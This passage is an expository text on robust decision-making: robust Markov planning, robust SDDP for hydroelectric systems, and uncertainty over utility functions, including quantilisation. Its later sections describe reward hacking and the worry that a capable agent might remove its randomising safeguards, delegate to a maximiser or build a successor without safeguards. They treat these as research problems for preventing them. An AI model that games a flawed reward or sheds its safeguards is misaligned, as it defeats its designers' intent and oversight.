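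Suppose the fleet can be in good, fair, worn or failing condition, with current value estimates v = (10, 12, 14, 20) in units of €100,000. These have the same spacing as option A's losses, so half their range is again 5. In a year when the fleet is in fair condition, the town can use its own workshop or a specialist firm. It has sixteen times as many service records for the workshop as for the firm, so it sets the workshop's ℓ1 radius to a quarter of the firm's.

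| | Own workshop | Specialist firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost this year | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Nominal distribution next year | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Ordinary update | 1.0 + 0.9 × 12.4 = 12.16 | 1.5 + 0.9 × 11.3 = 11.67 |
| ℓ1 radius | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Penalty | 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.225 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9 |
| Robust update | 12.385 | 12.57 |

The firm is better by 0.49 under the ordinary update, but the workshop is better by 0.185 under the robust one. The new value for a fair fleet is 12.385. The planners repeat the calculation for the other three conditions before starting the next pass.

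### When the ball cannot change the policy

This result depends on the two options having different radii. If both had a radius of 0.05, both would have a penalty of 0.225 and the firm would stay ahead.

The same holds for the whole problem. With a common radius ε, the penalty γε × (centred dual norm of v) is the same for every state and action. Adding a constant to all the values leaves their centred dual norm unchanged, so the robust values are the ordinary ones plus the penalty divided by 1 − γ, and the best policy is the same as in the ordinary problem. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the half-range of the final values is 5, a common ℓ1 radius of 0.1 raises the total cost from every state by 0.45/0.1 = 4.5.

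This argument assumes that every radius is small enough for the worst case to leave all probabilities non-negative. In the example, the firm's smallest nominal probability is 0.05, so the ℓ1 formula is exact whatever the values are only up to a radius of 0.1. It is still exact at the example's radius of 0.2 because the worst case takes probability from the good condition, which has 0.6. In a large model, most next states have a nominal probability of zero, so no positive radius meets the condition. The planners can then solve the exact dual in each update or rule out the impossible transitions.

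Ruling out impossible transitions also makes a common radius useful again, because the penalty for each action then depends only on the states that the action can reach. A robot walking beside a cliff has a larger penalty than one in the middle of a field, since the states it can reach differ more in value.

### One budget for all the actions in a state

If each action has its own ball, the distributions for all actions can take their worst case at once. In the *s-rectangular* version, each state has one radius that limits the errors for all its actions together. The policy may randomise, and the worst case is taken after the policy fixes the action probabilities π(a) but before an action is drawn.

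Suppose the worst case uses a part b(a) of the radius on action a. The expected future cost then rises by the sum of π(a)b(a), times the centred dual norm of v. The parts must satisfy ‖b‖p ≤ ε, so Hölder's inequality applies a second time, and the largest possible sum is ε‖π‖q. The penalty is thus

γ × ε × (centred dual norm of v) × ‖π‖q.

The norm ‖π‖q is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and k^(−1/p) for one that spreads its probability equally over k actions, so randomising lowers the penalty for every finite p. Randomising hedges between errors that cannot all be at their worst at once, as does the coin toss at Ellsberg's urn.

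Kumar and colleagues derive the best policy. Let Q(a) be the ordinary update for action a, and let τ be the penalty for a policy that does not randomise. In terms of costs, the robust value x solves

(Σ max(0, x − Q(a))^p)^(1/p) = τ,

and the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to max(0, x − Q(a))^(p−1). Actions that cost more than x have probability zero. For p = 1 the power is zero, so the policy randomises equally over the k cheapest actions. The planners find k by sorting the actions and minimising (the sum of the k lowest Q(a) + τ)/k.

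The table applies this to the workshop and the firm, with one radius of 0.2 covering both.

| p | τ | Best probabilities, firm and workshop | Robust value | Robust value of always choosing the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 | 12.365 | 12.57 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.63, 0.37 | 12.835 | 13.02 |
| ∞ | 2.16 | 1, 0 | 13.83 | 13.83 |

Randomising has no advantage at p = ∞, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to every entry separately and so allows the full error for every action at once.

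Kumar and colleagues describe s-rectangular sets as less conservative, but whether they are depends on the radius. A joint ℓ1 ball of radius 0.2 lies inside the set formed by two separate balls of radius 0.2 and contains the set formed by two separate balls of radius 0.1. The best robust values are 12.57 for the separate balls of radius 0.2, 12.365 for the joint ball and 12.12 for the separate balls of radius 0.1.

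The norm of the policy resembles the entropy bonus that reinforcement-learning systems often use to keep an agent trying different actions. Designers usually choose the weight of that bonus by trial, but here the radius and the spread of the values determine the weight, which can differ between states. In their earlier paper, Kumar and colleagues contrast the result with the common softmax rule, which gives some probability even to useless actions. For p = 1 and p = 2, a pass of robust value iteration has the same time complexity as an ordinary pass, and other values of p add only logarithmic factors.

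### How many samples a robust policy needs

Often the nominal distributions have to come from a simulator. Clavier and colleagues count how many draws a learner needs if it samples every state and action equally often, uses the observed frequencies as ŵ, and then solves the robust problem. In their formula σ is the radius, and ε, for this formula only, is the accuracy sought in the worst-case value. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples is of order

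SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²),

up to logarithmic factors and for small enough ε. They prove a matching lower bound for nearly the whole range of radii, so no method can do substantially better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). The two agree when σ is below 1 − γ, and above that the robust problem needs fewer samples by a factor of σ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, total rewards can reach 100. For an accuracy of 1, the ordinary problem needs a million samples for each state and action, up to constants and logarithmic factors, while the robust problem with σ = 0.5 needs 20,000.

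The saving comes from the shape of the values. An error in a transition probability matters only to the extent that the next states differ in value, and the ball reduces those differences. To see this for a total variation ball of radius σ and costs between 0 and 1, let m and M be the lowest and highest robust values. The highest is at most 1 + γM. From any state, the worst case can send the process to the most expensive state with probability at least σ, so the lowest is at least γ((1 − σ)m + σM). Subtracting the two gives

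M − m ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − σ)).

At γ = 0.99, the limit on the spread of the values is 100 without a ball and about 2 with σ = 0.5. Clavier and colleagues base their proof on a bound of this kind.

The accuracy is for the worst-case value, so 20,000 samples may not be enough to find a good policy for the nominal model. But the result removes one objection to robust learning. An earlier bound for ℓp balls grew like 1/(1 − γ)⁴ at larger radii, so at γ = 0.99 the robust problem would have needed a hundred times as many samples as the ordinary one.

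In an s-rectangular set, the actions in each state share one uncertainty budget. This needs no more samples than a separate ball for each action, once the joint radius is scaled up by A^(1/p), where A is the number of actions. It may need fewer if the best policy does not randomise, because the worst case then perturbs only one action in each state. The matching lower bound for s-rectangular sets covers only the ℓ∞ norm.

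### One ball around the whole model

Rectangular sets include models in which every distribution has its largest error at once. In their 2025 paper, Kumar and colleagues argue that such models are very unlikely and that rectangular sets consist mostly of them. They compare a sphere with the smallest cube around it. The sphere fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. They propose a single ℓp ball around the complete table of transition probabilities, so that a large error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere.

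The proof that the problem is hard for general sets does not cover ℓp balls. It translates an integer program with many constraints into a set with as many flat sides, and a ball with p strictly between 1 and ∞ has no flat sides. For p = 1 the translation works but produces an integer program with one simple constraint, which is easy to solve. For p = ∞, a ball around the whole table is the same as separate balls, so the usual methods apply. Kumar and colleagues conclude only that the problem is potentially tractable.

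Their method writes the large ball as a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the radius among the states and actions. In every rectangular set, the worst case shifts probability in the same direction k from every state, by an amount proportional to that state's share b of the radius. For a fixed policy and in terms of costs, the total cost therefore rises by the largest value, over b and k, of

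γ (k·v)(d·b) / (1 − γ k·v_b).

Here v holds the nominal values and d holds the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The vector v_b is the value the policy would have if b were the cost in each state. The numerator combines the harm of one shift with the number of times it occurs. The denominator accounts for feedback, since a shift can send the process to states where further shifts are large.

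The formula evaluates a given policy, and Kumar and colleagues report that their algorithms for it do much better than brute-force search. One can find the best policy by combining such an evaluation with gradient steps. The number of steps grows as the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many steps.

The formula is a better measure of pessimism than volume, because the worst case is a single model. For a small radius, the denominator is close to 1, and the penalty is proportional to ε times the total number of visits with separate balls and to ε‖d‖q with one ball. If a policy visits 100 states equally often, the penalty with separate balls is 100 times as large for p = 1, 10 times as large for p = 2, and the same for p = ∞.

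Even this comparison favours the single ball, because it gives both sets the same radius. Suppose each of the 100 distributions has a sampling error of about 0.1 in ℓ2 distance. The error of the whole table is then about 0.1 × √100 = 1, so a single ball needs a radius of 1 to contain the true distributions, and its penalty is the same as that of separate balls of radius 0.1. If the policy spends most of its time in a few states, the single ball is more pessimistic, because the worst case can use the whole radius there. A single ball suits a planner who believes that only a few of the distributions are badly wrong but does not know which.

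### Planning a hydroelectric system week by week

A reservoir's water level can take any value, so planners cannot list its states. They cannot list its possible histories either, because ten possible inflows a week give 10^52 sequences in a year. Pereira and Pinto developed *stochastic dual dynamic programming* (SDDP) in 1991 to run the Brazilian power system. Füllner and Rebennack (2025), in *Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming and Its Variants*, describe how it approximates the expected future cost as a function of the water level. The algorithm repeats two passes:

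1. A forward pass samples a sequence of inflows and makes each week's decision with the current approximation.
2. A backward pass returns through the weeks and adds a straight-line lower bound on the expected future cost at each water level visited.

Standard SDDP requires that the inflows in different weeks be independent.

Philpott, de Matos and Kapelevich's *Distributionally robust SDDP* (2018) places an ℓ2 ball around each week's inflow distribution. Only the backward pass differs from standard SDDP. For each water level visited, it finds the worst distribution in the ball and uses it to compute the slope of the new line, as in the cutting-plane method described earlier. Philpott and colleagues prove that the algorithm still converges with probability one under the usual assumptions. They apply it to a model of New Zealand's electricity system that minimises the expected fuel cost of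 thermal plants over a horizon of weeks while meeting demand at every node of the transmission network. Thermal plants, turbines, spillways and reservoirs have capacity limits, and the weekly inflows are the only uncertain quantity.

*A Study of Distributionally Robust Multistage Stochastic Optimization* (2017) uses an ℓ∞ ball in a smaller model with one reservoir, one thermal generator and 52 weeks. For each scenario it calculates the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, 1.96√(ŵᵢ(1 − ŵᵢ)/N) with N samples, and uses the largest as the ball's radius.

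*Data driven SDDP* (2022) drops the assumption of independent weeks and estimates the probabilities from a history in which each week depends on the last. With sparse data, the estimated costs are too low, and a k = 2 ball corrects this by penalising variance. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Multistage Convex Optimization*, use Wasserstein balls instead of ℓp balls. They report that with little data, the resulting plans can outperform both non-robust and fully robust ones on inventory and hydrothermal problems.

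*InFlow* (2026) measures how much performance a cautious policy loses when the nominal model is correct. It applies the Kullback–Leibler penalty of multiplier preferences to seasonal energy storage and simulates every policy on the same 9,000 years of inflows drawn from the nominal model.

| Policy | Mean yearly cost | Mean cost in the worst tenth of years | Worst year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 0.0749 | 0.319 | 0.690 |
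| Mildly robust | 0.0751 (+0.2%) | 0.306 (−4.2%) | 0.674 |
| Strongly robust | 0.0783 (+4.6%) | 0.284 (−11.2%) | 0.643 |

The mild policy lowers the cost of bad years by roughly 90 units for each unit it adds to the mean cost. Moving from the mild policy to the strong one lowers it by only about 7 units for each further unit of mean cost. As in the single-period problems, the first small amount of robustness gives by far the best trade-off.

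### Fifty-two bad weeks in a row

If each week has its own ball, the worst case can make every week dry. Suppose each week has ten equally likely inflows, costs fall in proportion to the inflow, and the ℓ2 radius is 0.1, just inside the limit for the simple formula. The worst case then lowers each week's expected inflow by 0.1 × √10 = 0.32 standard deviations. Over 52 independent weeks, these reductions add up to 2.3 standard deviations of the annual total. The average year in the worst case is as dry as a one-in-88 year under the nominal distribution.

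The ℓ∞ rule from the 2017 study is more extreme. With a hundred samples for each week, its radius is 0.059, and only about one nominal year in 9,000 is as dry as the average worst-case year.

Whether such years are too pessimistic depends on why the planners doubt the nominal distribution. If they worry about sampling error and have separate records for each week, the errors in different weeks mostly cancel. With a hundred records for each week, an ℓ2 radius of 0.0072 is enough for the worst-case annual inflow to lie below the true expected inflow 95% of the time. The ℓ2 coverage radius for a hundred records, 0.273, is almost forty times as large.

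If the concern is a drier climate, the errors are all in the same direction, and the plan should prepare for a run of slightly drier weeks. The weekly balls describe the total effect well, but they also allow the climate to be dry one week and wet the next. When the unknown quantity is constant, a set of hypotheses with a single worst prior fits better, as it did in the share-trading test.

Besides being faster, separate balls prevent reversals, as the enlarged set does in the almanac example. The town therefore never has a reason to abandon its plan halfway.

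A planner can therefore keep separate balls and choose the radius by its effect over the whole horizon. After solving the problem, the planner simulates a few hundred years under the worst-case distributions and shows the results to a hydrologist. If the hydrologist considers the simulated climate impossible, the radius is too large, however reasonable it seemed for a single week.

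## Uncertainty about the utility function instead of the distribution

So far the probabilities have been uncertain and the utilities known, but the reverse can also be true. Suppose the town uses a program to choose among four routing plans for its ploughs. Its engineers used the plans in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of past storms, and the program scores them 0, 2, 4 and 10. These scores are utilities, so higher is better throughout this section. The plan with the highest score is the one the engineers used least, and the score may leave out something they knew, such as a hill that ambulances have to climb. The program sets the probability of picking each plan, so only the scores are uncertain.

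Let f be the vector of scores, ν = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) the *reference distribution* and μ the distribution with which the program picks a plan. The true utility function g is unknown, but it lies in an L^p ball around f:

(Σ νᵢ|gᵢ − fᵢ|^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

Because of the weights νᵢ, an error on a common plan uses up more of the radius than an equal error on a rare one. With p = 1, an error of 10 on the rarest plan uses up as much as an error of 2.5 on the most common.

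### The worst utility function

In 2023 a researcher who writes as Diffractor proved a formula for the worst case on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on the safety of AI systems. With Lᵢ = μᵢ/νᵢ as the density ratio, the lowest expected utility of μ over the ball is

μ·f − ε × (Σ νᵢLᵢ^q)^(1/q).

The penalty is the radius times the L^q norm of the density ratio. In the Cressie–Read balls, such a norm limits how far nature can move the distribution, whereas here it penalises the agent for moving away from ν.

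The proof has the same two parts as the one for ℓp balls. Let h = g − f be the error in the scores.

1. The error changes the expected utility by Σ μᵢhᵢ = Σ νᵢLᵢhᵢ. By the weighted form of Hölder's inequality, this sum is at least −ε times the L^q norm of L.
2. For finite p > 1, the error hᵢ = −ε(Lᵢ/‖L‖q)^(q−1) attains that bound, where ‖L‖q is the weighted norm in the formula. Since p(q − 1) = q, the error has weighted norm exactly ε, and multiplying it by νᵢLᵢ and adding up gives −ε‖L‖q.

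At p = 1, the worst-case error affects only the plans with the largest density ratio. At p = ∞, it lowers every score by ε.

The two complications of the earlier formula disappear here. Errors in utilities do not have to sum to zero, so there is no constant to subtract, and utilities can be negative, so the formula is exact at every radius. But when p is finite, νᵢ must be positive for every option i the agent might use. If νᵢ = 0, the ball places no limit on gᵢ, so any positive probability of picking option i makes the worst case infinitely bad.

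### Why picking at random can be strictly better

For an agent that always picks option i, the formula reduces to fᵢ − ε/νᵢ^(1/p). The table compares four ways of choosing a plan, for p = 2 and ε = √7.2 ≈ 2.683.

| Rule | Expected score | Penalty | Worst-case expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plan 3 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Always plan 4 | 10 | 8.49 | 1.52 |
| Copy the engineers | 2.4 | 2.68 | −0.28 |
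| Plan 3 one time in three, plan 4 otherwise | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The last rule, μ = (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3), is the best possible. Mixing in plan 3 raises the guarantee from 1.52 to 2, although plan 3 alone has a much worse guarantee than plan 4.

This cannot happen with one known utility function, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts, which never exceeds the largest of them. At best, the agent is indifferent between the mixture and its best part.

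With a ball, the two pure rules have different worst cases. The worst function for plan 4 lowers its score by 8.49, and the worst function for plan 3 lowers its score by 6. No single function in the ball lowers both scores by that much, because that would take a radius of 3.79. Against the mixture, the worst function lowers plan 3 by 2 and plan 4 by 8, so that both are worth 2. Each plan in the mixture hedges the other, as in the coin toss at Ellsberg's urn.

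As in s-rectangular planning, this works only if the worst case cannot depend on the draw. If it could, the mixture would be worth 0.34, the average of −2 and 1.52 with weights of one third and two thirds.

### The best distribution

For finite p, the best distribution reweights ν:

μᵢ = a × νᵢ × max(fᵢ − b, 0)^(p−1),

where a makes the probabilities add up to 1 and b is a threshold below which the agent never picks an option. (At p = 1, read the last factor as 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.) Diffractor finds this form by a marginal argument. If shifting a little probability from one option in use to another raised the worst case, the distribution would not be optimal, so the marginal gains must be equal. Diffractor describes this step as having only a "physics level of rigor".

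For a finite list of options, a short argument completes it. Choose b so that Σ νᵢ max(fᵢ − b, 0)^p = ε^p.

1. Take the utility function that lowers every score above b to b and leaves the others alone. Its distance from f is exactly ε, so it is in the ball. Under it no option is worth more than b, so no distribution can guarantee more than b.
2. The reweighted distribution has an expected score of b + aε^p and a penalty of aε^p. It therefore guarantees b.

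The threshold therefore equals the value of the best guarantee. In the example, b = 2 because 0.2 × 2² + 0.1 × 8² = 7.2. The weights are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for plan 3 and 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for plan 4, or one third and two thirds after scaling them to sum to 1.

The exponent determines how strongly the agent favours high scores. The next table keeps ε at 2.683.

| p | Best distribution | Guaranteed expected utility |
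|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.28 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 4.22 |
| ∞ | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 7.32 |

A larger p gives a smaller ball here, the reverse of unweighted ℓp norms, because a norm weighted by probabilities never falls as p rises. At p = ∞ the penalty is ε whatever the agent does, so the agent picks the highest-scoring option in the support of ν. For finite p, the program's solution starts to mix plans once ε exceeds 6 × 0.1^(1/p), which is 0.6 for p = 1, 1.90 for p = 2 and 2.78 for p = 3.

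### Quantilisation

When p = 1, the reference probability of every option above the threshold is scaled up by a common factor, and the other options get probability zero. With ε = 1, the threshold is 2.67, and the program picks plan 3 with probability 2/3 and plan 4 with probability 1/3. This is the same as drawing at random from the top 30% of the engineers' choices, ranked by score.

Jessica Taylor proposed this rule in 2015 under the name *quantilisation*, as a safer alternative to maximising a utility function that omits things people care about. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor was a fellow, announced the work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the main guarantee. An agent that draws from the top tenth of a reference distribution picks no option more than ten times as often as that distribution does, so its expected cost is at most ten times as high. If it draws from the top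 hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times. Among strategies that keep expected cost within such a limit, quantilisation is optimal.

Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy had therefore established the case p = 1 before Diffractor generalised it. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* states the assumption as an unknown cost that is never negative and has a bounded average under the reference distribution. Diffractor's ball also allows errors that make an option better than its score, but these errors never occur in the worst case.

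The guarantee depends on this assumption, and similar assumptions lead to different rules. Suppose the engineers know only that the errors, gains included, average at least −1 over their past choices. Plan 4's true utility could then be −1,000, if plan 1's were high enough to compensate. Only copying the engineers guarantees anything, namely 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. Suppose instead that the average size of the errors is at most 1 and that the planner can justify assuming no single error exceeds 3. Always picking plan 4 then guarantees 7, far more than the 2.67 that quantilisation guarantees without the cap.

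A bounded average error is also hard to check for rare options. If the engineers have used plan 4 in only three storms, they may not have seen the kind of storm in which it fails, and using the ball means assuming that their record reflects the danger. MIRI makes the related point that quantilisation depends strongly on how people specify the reference distribution.

### Errors that repeat

An agent that draws from the top tenth independently in each of five rounds can make a sequence of choices 100,000 times as likely as the reference distribution does. If the unknown cost depends on the whole sequence, the upper bound on the expected cost rises by the same factor. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

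Kosoy avoids the compounding by assuming that the hidden cost is a penalty in the reward at each step of a Markov decision process. The best policy can then depend only on the current state and, with a constant discount factor, need not change over time. A polynomial-time algorithm finds it, so quantilising is not fundamentally harder than maximising.

The formula also applies to sequences of decisions if the transition probabilities are known. A policy's expected return is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times d, the expected discounted number of visits, so it is linear in the rewards, just as expected utility is linear in g. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) puts one unweighted ℓp ball of radius α around the whole table of rewards and shows that the worst-case return is the nominal return minus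 α‖d‖q.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the visits add up to 10. If α = 1, the penalties are as follows.

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits to one state–action pair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Visits spread equally over four pairs | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

A single ball around all the rewards is easier to handle than one around all the transition probabilities, because errors in the rewards don't change how often a given policy visits each state. Gadot and colleagues show that some stationary policy is optimal, and that the best worst-case return is the same whether the policy or the reward is chosen first. However, value iteration converges to the solution for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the ball, which can be much larger than the ball itself. They therefore use a policy-gradient method and prove that it converges.

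With s-rectangular reward sets, the penalty again applies to the policy's action probabilities. Derman and colleagues show that particular reward sets reproduce well-known regularisers of this kind, and that planning against these sets converges as fast as ordinary planning.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a similar penalty to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI system raises a flawed measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. The method maximises the measured reward minus λ√χ², where χ² is the chi-squared distance between the new policy's visits and those of a trusted base policy. The p = 2 formula would have √(1 + χ²) in place of √χ².

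Centring accounts for the difference. If the designers know that the errors in the measured reward average zero under the base policy, the penalty uses the centred norm of the density ratio, which is √χ² for p = 2. Copying the base policy then has no penalty, so in the plough example it guarantees the full 2.4. Always picking plan 4 guarantees 1.95, and the one-third mixture guarantees 2.63.

In large problems the density ratio cannot be computed directly, so the method in *Correlated Proxies* estimates its logarithm from samples and subtracts a multiple of the estimated ratio from each reward. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), derives a max-min policy against errors in the measured reward, after normalising that reward under the reference policy. The normalisation requires a variance, which involves the square of a mean. Squaring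 a sample mean overestimates that square on average, so the method draws a second, independent batch from the reference policy.

### Would the agent keep randomising?

Any safety method that relies on random choice faces a standard objection. An agent with one utility function never needs to randomise, so if it can rewrite itself, it has a reason to remove any randomising that sometimes leads to worse options. Diffractor argues that this objection fails for an agent that ranks distributions by their worst case over a set of utility functions. Such an agent strictly prefers the mixture, so it has no reason to remove the randomising, however capable it becomes.

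The claim applies to agents that learn and act over time, provided they update the set as follows. After seeing some history, the agent restricts each utility function in the set to what can still happen and multiplies it by the probability of that history. It then adds a constant equal to the expected utility that its policy earns under that function in all the other histories. Diffractor proves that, judged from the start, acting on the updated set is at least as good as switching to any other utility function or set of them.

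Because of the constant, the right choice now depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a foundation doesn't know whether its late founder cared only about schools or only about clinics. It will receive one of two bequests, with equal probability. The first is worth 10 and must go to schools. The second is worth 4, and the foundation can divide it freely between schools and clinics.

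| Use of the second bequest | Expected value if the founder cared about schools | Expected value if the founder cared about clinics | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| All to clinics | 5 | 2 | 2 |

If the second bequest arrives and the trustees consider it alone, they split it, because that guarantees 2 whatever the founder wanted. The plan that is best from the start gives all of it to clinics, to balance a school bequest that never came. This is the commitment response to new data from the section on updated priors, with utility functions in place of hypotheses, and the trustees need the same discipline to follow it. A real agent would also have to work out what it would have done in every other branch.

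Readers of the post raised several doubts, the most serious being that most of the difficulty lies in obtaining the bound on the average error. Given a tight bound, an ordinary quantiliser that chooses one policy at the start is already stable, because the bound can hold only if any policy that builds a harmful maximiser has a very low reference probability. Such a bound is hard to obtain because simple reference distributions do not separate policies that build other optimisers from those that don't, and policies that build them may make up most of the top-scoring fraction.

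A similar worry is that a satisficing agent might delegate to a maximiser. MIRI's reply is that a quantiliser avoids this if delegation is very unlikely under its reference distribution, so safety again depends on the choice of that distribution. Human behaviour is a natural candidate, but people do build optimisers. One commenter also pointed out that testing whether a reference distribution is safe requires running it, including any dangerous samples.

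The same critic doubted that keeping the same set of utility functions through every observation has much to do with whether an agent would build a successor without its safeguards. Another critic was uneasy that the method needs actual randomness, and suggested quantilising over the worst tenth of the possible utility functions instead of taking the single worst.
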